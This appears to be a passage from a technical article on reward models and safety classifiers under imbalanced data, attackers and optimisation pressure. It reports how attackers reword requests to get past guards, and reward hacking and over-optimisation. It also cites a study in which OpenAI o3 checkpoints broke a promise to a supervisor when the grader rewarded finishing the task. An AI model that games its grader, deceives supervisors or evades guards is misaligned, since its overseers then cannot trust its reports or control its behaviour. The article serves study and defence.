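Learned weights also helped with unreliable labels. Google's language model Gemini 3 Flash relabelled the Arena pairs and agreed with the human choice 68% of the time. Adding 110,000 of its labels to 45,000 human ones gave a worse model than the human labels alone when training was unweighted, but the mixture did best with learned weights. When the researchers mixed in comparisons that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users, the weights on those pairs fell during training, and performance mostly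 recovered.

The calculation takes a lot of compute, but developers can do it on a small model. Weights learned on a model with half a billion parameters also improved reward models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. A simple rule that computes a pair's weight from its text worked on new pairs.

These weights favour pairs that help on the target, which may or may not be the rare ones. Someone still has to choose the target. The baselines were unweighted training, several ways of selecting or weighting individual pairs, and direct training on target data. None used a plain weight per topic, so the experiments don't show how much of the gain that would have achieved.

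### Class weights in preference optimisation

Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested frequency weights more directly, though in a language model trained on preference pairs rather than in a separate reward model. Their model extracts passages from patients' messages and labels them with 8 categories and 33 subcategories, some of them rare. In each pair, the preferred output is the correct annotation and the rejected one contains a realistic mistake. They set each pair's weight according to the rarest category in it, using Cui and colleagues' effective-number formula.

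These are the results for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. F1 is the average over categories, subcategories and passages:

| Training | Mean F1 |
|---|---|
| Before preference training | 77.91% |
| Plain preference training | 72.65% |
| With class weights | 74.68% |
| With extra weight on the words that matter | 75.35% |
| With a term that keeps correct outputs probable | 78.79% |
| With all three additions | 80.80% |

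Class weights gained two points, but the model was still worse than before preference training. The larger problem was that training on pairs had made correct outputs less probable, which class weights don't address. The table also has no row that combines the stabilising term with the other addition but leaves out class weights, so it is unclear how much the class weights contributed to the final 80.80%.

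With all three additions, F1 rose from 31% to 59% on one category with 163 examples but fell by 5 points on another with 162, so frequency evidently didn't determine which categories improved.

### Pairs that break a shortcut

Reward models also learn to favor attributes that often accompany preferred answers. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They used a language model to rewrite answers so that each exaggerated one attribute, then compared people's choices of the better version with those of reward models and language-model judges. The models' choices differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of pairs.

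The imbalance behind such errors can be mild. In 2,500 pairs from a widely used training set, annotators chose the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one response contained it, compared with 65.5% for list formatting. Yet jargon was one of the reward models' strongest biases, with the models disagreeing with people on more than half of the test pairs.

The remedy is counterfactual augmentation, which creates the missing pairs. When neither response in a pair has much jargon, GPT-4o rewrites the rejected one to add some. The developer then pairs this rewrite with the original preferred response, keeps the same labels, and fine-tunes the reward model on such pairs along with ordinary comparisons from Arena.

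After fine-tuning, the reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with no noticeable change on RewardBench, a general test of reward models. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Before fine-tuning, the models scored responses with lists higher about as often as people preferred them, and flattering responses higher less often than people did, so there was no excess preference to correct. With 100 test pairs per attribute, the smaller changes are uncertain.

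The overcorrection makes sense because the response with the attribute loses in every new pair. A reward model trained on these pairs can learn that lists are bad, even where people want them. Adding some pairs in which a good list beats poor prose should help, although Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't try this.

Length-balanced sampling works with existing pairs. Zhang and colleagues split the data into pairs whose preferred response is at least as long as the rejected one, with share $f^+$, and pairs whose preferred response is shorter, with share $f^-$. They then draw from the first group with probability

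$$\hat f^{+} = \frac{e^{f^{+}/\tau}}{e^{f^{+}/\tau} + e^{f^{-}/\tau}}$$

If the longer response wins in 70% of pairs, $\tau = 1$ reduces that share to 60%, and larger values bring it closer to 50%. But when $\tau$ is below about 0.47, the formula makes the imbalance worse, so anyone who copies it should check the resulting shares.

The effect of the sampling alone is unknown. Zhang and colleagues used these reward models to pick training data for a language model. Results got worse when they removed the length correction, but they removed the sampling and the length term in the loss together, so either part could be responsible.

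### Why noisy preferences are risky to upweight

Image labels in vision benchmarks are mostly right, so a large weight on a rare class mostly amplifies correct information. Preference labels are much less reliable, and a wrong one trains the model to prefer the worse response. *Command A* reports that, in maths training, fine-tuning still worked when some example solutions were incorrect, but correctness was critical for preference pairs because an error could invert the preference.

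When only a few examples bear on a question, most of their labels may be wrong. With five pairs and a 5% chance of error in each label, the majority is wrong about 0.1% of the time. With a 30% chance of error, it is wrong 16% of the time. When the majority is wrong, giving the pairs a weight of 50 makes the model learn the wrong answer more firmly.

Labelling errors also concentrate in rare groups. Suppose the longer response is better in 95 of 100 pairs, and annotators mislabel 5% of pairs at random. On average, they correctly label 4.75 of the five pairs in which the shorter response is better, but they also mislabel 4.75 of the other 95 as favouring the shorter response. Half of the pairs labelled as favouring the shorter response are therefore errors, although 95% of all labels are correct. If annotators mislabel 20% of pairs, errors make up 83% of this group. Mislabelled photographs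 do less harm of this kind because the errors spread over many classes.

Concentrating training on doubtful pairs can make a model worse. Zhang and colleagues trained a language model on data from a live-shopping service, using only the 30% of pairs whose labels conflicted most with the other criteria. It scored 0.48 in comparisons where the starting model counts as 1. Training on the 30% that conflicted least gave 1.43, better than the 1.33 from using all the data. Conflicts also occur in UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset, where the judgement on one criterion conflicts with the overall judgement in nearly 30% of examples.

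Giving more weight to high-loss pairs, as focal loss does, is therefore especially dangerous here. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) proposes a related method that needs no group labels. In each batch, it shifts weight toward the pairs with the highest loss, within a set limit. This protects rare kinds of pairs that nobody has identified, but mislabeled pairs also have high losses, and only the limit restrains their influence.

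Hard pairs are less likely to be mislabelled when a program can check the answers. In *Plug-and-Play Training Framework for Preference Optimization*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2024) gave maths problems weights from 1 to about 2, depending on how often the model failed them. Across twelve combinations of model and training method, accuracy on 500 problems rose in eight, stayed the same in two and fell in two. The average gain was 0.6 points, or three problems, so this kind of weighting improved accuracy only slightly even with clean labels.

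Oversampling also carries a risk because it repeats data. *Command A* reports that the reward model's performance collapsed during a second pass over the training data. Oversampling a rare slice sixfold repeats each of its pairs six times in one pass, so a moderate loss weight or new pairs would be safer.

### When the minority disagrees

Rare choices can also reflect a real difference in preference. In the earlier example, where 10% of annotators prefer the shorter of two answers, weighting the two groups equally reduces the 2.2-point gap between the scores to zero, so the reward model favors neither length. That may be a fair compromise, but it gives neither group what it wants. If the 10% were careless clicks, the same weights would erase a preference that everyone shares.

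The labels alone don't show whether someone who chose a short answer really prefers short answers or made a careless error. Having the same people repeat their judgements can distinguish the two, because someone with a real preference will choose short answers consistently, whereas careless errors should vary from one occasion to the next.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove that a single reward model can't represent sufficiently diverse preferences. They instead learn several by alternating between assigning people to groups and fitting a reward model to each group. They train the policy to maximise the average reward of the worst-off group. They report that this worked with GPT-2, a small early language model, and with a 7-billion-parameter model when annotators' preferences differed. *MPO* (2025) objects that balancing competing objectives makes training unstable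 and that using several reward models takes a lot of compute.

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) avoids separate reward models by training on the preference loss of the worst-served group. Because this can hurt the average, it also offers a compromise:

$$(1-\chi)\cdot \text{average loss} + \chi \cdot \text{worst group's loss}$$

In the example about length, the ordinary solution has an average loss of 0.33, but the minority's loss is 2.30. Minimising only the worst group's loss gives both groups a loss of 0.69, which roughly doubles the average. Choosing $\chi$ therefore means deciding whose preferences count, which cannot be done by tuning on a validation set.

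Some evidence suggests that protecting the worst-performing group works in policy training. *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning* (2023) reports that two methods of this kind did better than a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. One was Group DRO, which had also helped with toxic comments. But *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) notes that a policy that does acceptably for every group still can't be set to follow one group's preferences. It instead builds a separate reward model for each country.

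Dividing people into groups recreates the problem within each group. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) studies models adapted to demographic groups. Each of its training pairs marks the group's most common answer as preferred and any other answer as rejected, even one that a large minority of the group chose. The study also had to merge divorced, separated and widowed respondents into one group. Alternatively, a reward model can predict a spread of scores for each response, which is one of the two main approaches described in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026). A developer can use the spread to detect that people disagree, even without knowing which groups they belong to.

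### Training on uneven preferences

For a reward model, most of the work is in the data, and the order below puts the cheap checks first:

1. For each pair, record the topic, the language, who judged it, and the length and formatting of both responses. Count the pairs in each slice and how often the response with a given attribute wins.
2. Train for one pass without weights, then measure the loss and ranking accuracy for each slice on carefully labelled held-out pairs. Logit adjustment and weight normalisation can be skipped unless the labels apply to single responses.
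3. Have a second person relabel a sample from each weak slice. If the labels are poor, fix them before giving them more weight.
4. If the labels are good but few, collect more. Set aside a few hundred as a target set for learned weights, or try mild fixed weights, and avoid repeating the same pairs many times.
5. For a suspected shortcut, ask people to compare matched responses first. If the reward model likes the attribute more than they do, add pairs in which it loses and some in which it deservedly wins.
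6. Where consistent groups of people disagree, use separate reward models if the operator will know which group a user belongs to. If not, choose the groups' weights explicitly and report the results for each group.

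## When attackers or a trained policy search for errors

Methods for long-tailed data correct for how often each class occurs, but they assume that the distribution of inputs within each class is the same in training and use. Photographs of beetles meet this assumption because beetles don't adapt to the classifier. But attackers rewrite harmful requests to get them past a safety classifier, and reinforcement learning pushes a policy toward outputs that the reward model overrates. Both shift the inputs toward the model's errors, so an error that was rare in the training data can become common in use.

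### How a small weak spot grows

Suppose a guard misses 90% of one unusual kind of harmful message and 5% of all others, and the unusual kind makes up 0.5% of harmful messages. The unusual kind then accounts for only 0.45 percentage points of the overall miss rate of about 5.4%. A developer comparing two guards on ordinary data could easily mistake a difference of that size for noise.

Attackers reword or disguise harmful requests until one gets through, then reuse or share what worked. As the share $s$ of harmful messages in the weak spot grows, the miss rate becomes

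$$0.90\,s + 0.05\,(1-s)$$

| Share in the weak spot | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.4% |
| 10% | 13.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% |
| 100% | 90% |

The rows differ only in $P(x \mid \text{harmful})$. The guard and the share of all messages that are harmful are the same throughout.

Giving the harmful class more weight in training doesn't prevent this. The weight multiplies the loss on every harmful example equally, so the weak spot's share of the class's total loss stays just as small. A weight of 199 on the weak spot alone would make it count as much as all other harmful messages together. But the developer has to know where the weak spot is to apply that weight, and attackers can then look for another.

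Attackers can also try more than once. If each try has a probability $p$ of success and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If a guard misses 1% of an attacker's messages, the attacker has a 63% chance of getting at least one through in 100 tries. To keep that chance at 1%, the guard could miss only about one message in 10,000.

Real tries are not independent. Resending a rejected message usually fails, while an attacker who learns from each rejection does better than the formula predicts. The operator can also limit the number of tries. If it suspends an account after five flagged messages, an attacker with a 1% chance per try has only about a 5% chance of getting a message through before the suspension, at least until they open another account.

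### Classification as a game

Spam filters had this problem two decades ago, when spammers learned to pad their emails with innocent words. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled it as a game between a classifier and an adversary who can alter only malicious inputs. Each alteration reduces the adversary's payoff, and getting a malicious input past the classifier increases it. The adversary's best strategy is to find the alteration that gets the input through with the smallest reduction, and to make it only if the reduction is smaller than the gain. Spammers, for example, won't alter an email so much that it no longer helps to sell their product.

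Let $A(x)$ be the version of input $x$ that the adversary sends. The distribution of malicious inputs that reach the classifier is then

$$P_A(x' \mid \text{malicious}) = \sum_{x:\,A(x) = x'} P(x \mid \text{malicious})$$

The class priors and the distribution of innocent inputs stay as they were, so logit adjustment has nothing to correct.

Dalvi and colleagues built a filter that accounts for the spammer's strategy. For each incoming email, it works out which spam messages a spammer would have turned into that email and adds up their probabilities. An email with just enough innocent words to pass the old filter then looks suspicious.

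They tested it on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. A simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to an email or replace up to 20 with synonyms. These are the numbers of spam messages missed when one false alarm cost as much as ten misses:

| What the spammer does | Ordinary filter | Adversary-aware filter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | – |
| Adds words | 481 | 93 |
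| Replaces words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding words raised the ordinary filter's miss rate from 20% to 100%. The adversary-aware filter brought the rate back to 20%, with no false alarms. It did less well against synonyms, but still missed far fewer messages than the ordinary filter.

These results are for an unusually well-informed defender, who knew which changes the spammer could make and the penalty the spammer incurred for each. The spammer, meanwhile, assumed that it was facing an ordinary filter. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep adapting in the word-adding version, the filter's performance alternated between two levels. Once spammers had used a word, the filter learned to associate it with spam. The spammers then dropped the word until the filter stopped associating it with spam, and then used it again.

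*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of models whose predictions change the data they later receive, describes this loop in general terms. Once in use, a model with parameters $\theta$ receives data from a distribution $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$. Retraining on that data changes $\theta$, which changes the distribution again. Developers who retrain a guard on its failures should therefore expect to retrain it again.

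Strategic classification applies similar reasoning to people who want a favourable decision and may have no bad intentions. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that predicts pupils' success from the number of books in their parents' home. If parents find out, they can buy books that nobody will read. In the model, acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so a person will change their input to gain acceptance if the change costs less than 2. The school wants its decision to be right for the number of books each family had before buying more.

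Suppose the school wants pupils with more than 60 books at home, and each extra book costs a family 0.1. The school should then require 80 books. A family with 61 can buy the 19 it needs for 1.9. A family with 60 would need 20, which cost 2, so it doesn't buy them. The school admits exactly the pupils it wants, but every family with 61 to 79 books has to buy some it didn't want.

Hardt and colleagues prove that a learner can efficiently find a nearly optimal rule for a broad class of costs that includes this one. For costs in general, even finding a good approximation is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method exists. They also tested their approach on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming and the assumed costs were somewhat wrong.

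Raising the threshold works because books cost money, but rewording a prompt takes almost no effort. According to *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026), which develops a more behaviourally realistic version of the game, researchers usually measure how hard a change is to make by how far it moves the input's features. That measure works poorly for text because someone with a language model can rewrite a whole prompt in seconds.

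An attacker gains little by evading a classifier if doing so defeats the purpose of the message. Hardt and colleagues point out that a spammer who removes a link to malware has little reason left to send the email. By the same reasoning, a guard that reads the chat model's response may be harder to evade than one that reads only the prompt, because the attacker still needs the response to contain the harmful information.

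### Long-tailed training under attack

A small branch of vision research studies class imbalance and attackers together. The attacker changes each pixel of a picture slightly, so that a person would notice nothing but the network gets it wrong. The usual defence is adversarial training:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{|\delta| \leq \epsilon} \text{loss}(x + \delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Before each update, the algorithm searches for the change $\delta$ to each training picture that raises the loss most without changing any pixel by more than $\epsilon$. It then trains the network on the altered pictures.

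Wu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness under Long-Tailed Distribution*, combined adversarial training with most of the standard methods for imbalance. They used CIFAR-10 at an imbalance ratio of 50 and allowed changes of up to 8/255 of the brightness range. Without adversarial training, a network recognised 77.2% of ordinary test pictures and none of the attacked ones. These are results with adversarial training, where the attacks come from AutoAttack, a standard collection:

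| Correction for imbalance | Ordinary pictures | Attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3% | 28.2% |
| Resampling | 58.6% | 24.3% |
| Effective-number weights with focal loss | 64.3% | 29.0% |
| LDAM margins | 63.2% | 28.7% |
| Final layer retrained with resampling | 70.9% | 28.6% |
| Weight normalisation | 72.7% | 29.8% |
| Logit adjustment after training | 74.3% | 30.5% |
| Logit adjustment in the loss | 74.5% | 30.6% |
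| RoBal (their own method) | 74.5% | 32.0% |

Logit adjustment in the loss raised accuracy by 12 points on ordinary pictures but by only 2.4 on attacked ones, so the additional correct answers were evidently easy to overturn. RoBal adds larger margins and a final layer that ignores the lengths of the feature and weight vectors. These changes raised accuracy on attacked pictures by another point and a half.

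Some apparent gains in robustness came from testing with weak attacks. Weight normalisation seemed to raise accuracy from 29.3% to 36.6% under PGD, a simpler attack than AutoAttack, but accuracy under AutoAttack hardly improved. PGD follows the gradient of the loss, and changing the scale of the logits makes that gradient less informative.

Wu and colleagues also found that common classes were more robust after training on long-tailed data than after training on balanced data. The network favors those classes, so an attacker must change a picture from one of them more to get it misclassified. An attacker therefore has good reason to choose the rare classes. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Long Tail*, note that an attacker can choose targets regardless of class frequency, and they train with larger changes to pictures from rare classes. In their theory, the distribution of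 attacked pictures explicitly depends on the current network, so it changes whenever the network changes.

RoBal is more complicated than it needs to be. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (Yue, Mou and colleagues, 2024) added its parts one at a time to a smaller network. Balanced softmax alone reached 29.5% accuracy on attacked pictures, the same as all of RoBal, and took 21 seconds per epoch instead of 39.

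Yue and colleagues then added data augmentation and beat RoBal by 6.66 points on a larger network, much more than any frequency correction had gained. This was surprising because earlier work on balanced data had found that augmentation alone didn't improve robustness. Almost none of the 14 alterations they tried helped on its own, so they attribute the gain to the variety of examples created by mixing them.

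Relying on class counts can also direct effort to the wrong classes. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) found in *TAET* that balanced softmax did poorly not only on the rarest classes but also on one class with many training images. Their method therefore identifies weak classes by their average loss during training. *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) also concludes that balanced softmax isn't enough to make rare classes robust.

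The most recent method, *Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Min and colleagues, 2026), attacks part of the training data every ten epochs and records which class the network mistakes each picture for. The network often mistakes attacked pictures from rare classes for one of a few common classes, so the method enforces a margin between those pairs of classes. On CIFAR-10 with an imbalance ratio of 50, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 37.4% overall and 30.6% on the eight rarest classes, compared with 32.3% and 24.5% for RoBal.

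Correcting for class frequency still contributed a good deal to this result. When Zhao and colleagues removed the correction in a related experiment, accuracy on attacked pictures from the rarest classes fell by 6.6 points, while removing any other part lowered it by at most 2.5. The standard methods are therefore worth keeping when there is an attacker. But after five years of work on this problem, the best of these networks still gets more than 60% of attacked pictures wrong.

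Attacks on guards are also less restricted than small pixel changes. A change of 8/255 leaves a picture looking the same, whereas someone attacking a guard can write a completely different message with the same purpose. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that anyone who studies a set of attack rules for security reasons should give at least one realistic case in which attackers would have to follow them. It is hard to think of a case for small pixel changes that also resembles an attack on a chatbot.

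The accuracy figures are averages over pictures that the attacker didn't choose. If 30.6% of attacked pictures from rare classes are still classified correctly, an attacker who can try three such pictures fails on all three only about 3% of the time, assuming the outcomes are independent. These experiments also start from labelled classes with known counts, but a safety classifier's weak spots often don't fall into such classes.

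### What optimisation does to a rare flaw

A reward model can suffer the same fate without anyone meaning to fool it. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of a policy's responses contains some flaw, such as an invented but impressive citation, that makes the reward model score it above all responses without the flaw. A developer who samples $n$ responses and keeps the highest-scoring one gets a flawed response whenever at least one of the $n$ has the flaw. The probability is $1 - 0.999^n$:

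| Responses sampled | Chance that the chosen one is flawed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 16 | 1.6% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |

The flaw would barely lower the reward model's accuracy on preference data. If both responses in each pair are random samples from the policy, only about 0.2% of pairs contain exactly one flawed response, so ranking all of those pairs wrongly lowers accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy it produces, so reward models with similar accuracy can lead to different policies.

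Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. Developers usually maximise the average reward minus $b$ times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. The best policy under this objective multiplies the starting probability of each response by a factor proportional to $e^{r/b}$, where $r$ is the response's reward.

The case of a single flaw is simple enough to work out. Suppose a share $p$ of the starting model's responses has the flaw, the reward model scores each of them $\Delta$ points above the others, and all the others score the same. If the trained policy has the flaw in a share $q$ of its responses, the objective is, up to a constant,

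$$q\Delta - b\left[q \ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}\right]$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $q$ to zero gives

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{\Delta}{b}$$

So training adds $\Delta/b$ to the log-odds of the flaw. Logit adjustment also adds a constant to log-odds, but there the developer chooses the constant to correct an error. Here the reward model's error determines it. With $p$ = 0.1% and $\Delta$ = 5:

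| Penalty strength $b$ | Factor $e^{\Delta/b}$ | Share of flawed responses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 148 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 22,026 | 96% |

Halving the penalty from 1 to 0.5 makes an occasional flaw nearly universal. A developer who had checked the policy at $b = 2$ would have had little warning.

### Over-optimisation

Reward over-optimisation occurs when a policy's score keeps rising but its responses get worse. According to *Chasing the Tail* (2025), Gao and colleagues drew attention to it in 2023, for both best-of-$n$ selection and reinforcement learning. Most analyses since then have related the damage to how far the reward model deviates from true quality over all responses. *Chasing the Tail* argues that the damage depends instead on the reward model's accuracy among the best responses.

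In best-of-16 selection, the chance that all 16 responses come from the worse half of the policy's outputs is 1 in 65,536. If the reward model can tell the halves apart, its mistakes in ranking responses within the worse half almost never affect which response it selects, whereas mistakes among the top few responses affect it nearly every time. So a developer with money for more preference pairs may gain more from comparisons between two good responses than from comparisons between a good one and a bad one. Pairs of good responses may be scarce in existing data, especially if the responses came from a weaker model than the policy.

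Imbalance can also occur in the reward criteria themselves. Some developers now score responses with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that an AI judge checks one by one. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorted 12,956 criteria for 500 prompts by what they ask for:

| Type of criterion | Share of total weight | Satisfied before training | Satisfied after |
|---|---|---|---|
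| The response contains something | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| The response avoids something | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

Training improved what the rubrics mostly rewarded, while scores on the criteria about things to avoid fell slightly. Responses also became longer and contained more incorrect claims. According to the paper, these are correlations, so they don't prove that the uneven weights caused the decline. If the weights were the cause, a developer could apply ordinary reweighting to the criteria. With equal weight on the two types, the measured improvement would have been about 6 points instead of 13, and adding material at the expense of accuracy would have earned less reward.

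How much a KL penalty helps depends on how the reward model's errors are distributed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) examines errors with a heavy tail, meaning that very large errors are rare but not rare enough. The formal condition is

$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{tx}\, P(\text{error} > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0$$

so the probability of a large error falls more slowly than any exponential. (This tail belongs to the distribution of scores and has nothing to do with rare classes.) The paper's result is that a KL penalty does not fix this kind of error.

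For example, suppose the probability of an error above $x$ is $1/x^2$, so that one response in a million is overrated by more than 1,000 points. Those responses are overrated by 2,000 points on average. If a policy produced them 1% of the time and otherwise behaved exactly like the starting model, its average score would rise by about 20 points, but its KL divergence from that model would be only about 0.08. If it instead used responses overrated by more than a million points, its average score would rise by about 20,000 points and the divergence would be about 0.22. No fixed KL penalty strength is enough to offset such gains in general, even though 99% of the responses would be no better than before.

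The same trick fails when errors are normally distributed with standard deviation 1. Errors above 1,000 are then so improbable that producing them 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 5,000, for a gain of only about 10 points. *Catastrophic Goodhart* also identifies cases in which true quality keeps rising even though the reward is somewhat wrong. Limiting scores to a fixed range caps the errors and so removes their heavy upper tail, but a policy can still exploit smaller errors, as in the earlier example.

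### Policies that respond to the grader

Best-of-$n$ selection and the KL formula only rescale the starting model's probabilities, so a flaw that occurs in one response in a billion would almost never turn up among 1,000 samples. A model that reasons about how its work will be scored could produce such a response more directly, by working out what the grader rewards.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking. They define it as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. It is difficult to observe, because a reward-seeking model and one that does what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt doesn't settle the matter either, since a capable model may recognise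 the test. Their method changes the model's beliefs by fine-tuning:

1. Generate thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, about a world in which the grader prefers one coding habit and some other authority prefers the opposite. The other authority may be the users or OpenAI's leadership.
2. Fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents in which the two preferences are swapped.
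3. Give both copies the same tasks and measure how often each shows the habit.

If $R$ is the rate of the habit, the measure is the difference in log-odds between the two copies:

$$\text{gap} = \text{logit}\,R(\text{grader for, other against}) - \text{logit}\,R(\text{grader against, other for})$$

A positive gap means behaviour follows the grader. The habits are matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks, so neither choice is better. Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on three models they had trained to please a known authority. The method mostly identified the right authority, but the model trained to please users still leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four evaluations.

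They then applied it to four checkpoints without safety training from the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3 model. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in favour of the grader grew during training, while the gaps between other authorities changed little. The increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations, and results were mixed on the other two.

The effect also appeared when honesty was at stake. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, and could then finish the job only by breaking the promise. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

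| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint looks very honest in one column and very dishonest in the other, although the columns differ only in what the documents described the grader as rewarding. A task about falsifying reports gave a similar pattern. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because the fine-tuning had side effects. For example, after training on the documents, both copies of the early checkpoint broke the promise much less often than before.

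Training models to cheat on tests made them shift further toward the grader's preferred habit. On short Python tasks, the average shift rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

With a reward-seeking policy, a flaw's frequency in past responses poorly predicts its future frequency. A developer could count flaws in a million old responses, weight the reward model's training accordingly and still miss a flaw that the policy adopts as soon as it learns that the grader rewards it. The experiments didn't test this directly, because they measured responses to preferences that the researchers had planted.

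### How much ordinary rarity still matters

Some people who send harmful messages don't try to evade the guard. In both Dalvi's and Hardt's models, people leave their input alone when changing it isn't worth it to them. Someone who types an insult in anger, or asks a dangerous question out of curiosity, probably won't spend hours rewording it.

For the guard with the 90% weak spot, the balance depends on how many people adapt. Assume that those who adapt send only messages from the weak spot and that everyone else's messages keep their old distribution. Among 1,000 harmful messages, the guard then misses:

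| Share of messages from people who adapt | Misses from people who don't | Misses from people who do |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 54 | 9 |
| 5.7% | 51 | 51 |
| 20% | 43 | 180 |

When the share is below about 6%, most misses are ordinary, and the methods for long-tailed data address the larger part of the problem. But people who persist may be after more dangerous information, so their successes may matter more. The operator also can't estimate the share from the guard's flags, because the guard didn't flag the messages that got through.

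Limited optimisation also leaves most of a policy's behaviour unchanged. Best-of-$n$ selection can multiply the probability of a response by at most $n$, so with four samples, a flaw in 1 of 1,000 responses appears in at most 0.4% of those chosen. With a KL penalty of $b = 2$, almost 99% of responses in the earlier example are still free of the flaw. A reward model that does well on ordinary responses remains useful when optimisation is this limited.

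The policy also doesn't choose its prompts. If 1% of prompts are in Welsh before training, 1% are in Welsh afterwards, and extra Welsh comparisons remain just as useful. They may even become more useful, because a reward model trained on few Welsh comparisons probably makes more errors on Welsh responses, and optimisation will find them. The same applies to a guard trained on little text in a language or dialect, because an attacker can choose to write in it. Filling such gaps won't stop a determined search, but it should leave fewer errors to find.

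## Finding and adding the examples that are missing

Reweighting makes better use of the examples a developer has but adds no new ones. Llama Guard's training data had about 67 self-harm prompts, and giving each a weight of 50 would still leave about 67. Developers who need more can look for them in live traffic, have a language model write them, or edit the ones they have. If other people are searching for a safety classifier's errors, its developers have to search for them too.

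### Choosing which traffic to label

OpenAI faced this problem when it built an early moderation classifier. Self-harm appeared in only 0.04% of the user prompts that Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, sampled, so an annotator would have to read about 2,500 random prompts to find one. They used active learning instead, in which the current classifier helps to choose what people label next:

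1. Draw a large random sample of traffic, mask personal information and score every item with the current classifier.
2. Select some items at random, some with a high score in any harm category, and some with a score near 0.5, where the classifier is least certain.
3. Sample groups of similar items in proportion to the square root of their size, so that large groups don't crowd out small ones.
4. Have people label the selected items, add these to the training set, retrain, and start again.

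To test this, they started from 6,000 labelled public examples and ran three rounds. In each round the classifier scored 500,000 items and people labelled about 2,000. These are the shares of labelled items that turned out to belong to each category:

| Category | Random selection | Active learning |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% |
| Hate with threats | 0.03% | 0.67% |
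| Any undesired content | 3.4% | About 40% |

With active learning, 2,000 labels yield about 37 self-harm items, compared with two under random selection. Finding 37 by random selection would take around 41,000 labels. Active learning also raised the classifier's AUPRC more than random selection did in every category.

The random part of the selection is worth keeping, even though it looks wasteful. High or uncertain scores only pick out items that the classifier already recognizes as possibly harmful. If it gives some kind of harm a score near zero, only random selection will bring examples of it to an annotator, and then only at their natural rate. Active learning is therefore much better at finding more examples of a known category than at discovering an unknown one. The random items also show how common each category is in live traffic, which the developer needs to know when setting thresholds.

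A small team can do something similar with simple tools. *Gandalf the Red* (2025) sorted more than 270,000 prompts by type of attack. It trained a logistic regression on text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's content) and repeatedly had a person label the prompt closest to the decision boundary. Each category took 100 to 200 labels. When random sampling found too few examples to start with, the researchers sometimes searched for prompts similar to a chosen text. They used this method to describe a research dataset, but a deployed filter would need more labels and more checking.

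The prompts this tool selected were often edge cases, such as a mix of English and Arabic in the category for non-English input. These are informative, but annotators also disagree about them most. Two annotators can disagree about every self-harm prompt and still agree on 99.9% of traffic, so Markov and colleagues checked each category separately, using ten items that annotators had labelled as undesired and ten that the classifier had scored above 50%.

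### Writing examples from a list of rules

Active learning only works if the traffic contains the harm. Requests for help with chemical weapons may be too rare to collect, and a developer would rather not wait for them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, instead had language models write the training data from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary English about what is forbidden and what is allowed. Their method has four main steps:

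1. Write rules for both sides. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes acquiring restricted chemicals, and the allowed list includes explaining school chemistry.
2. Have a language model without safety training write requests that cover every rule, and answers to them. Remove any refusals.
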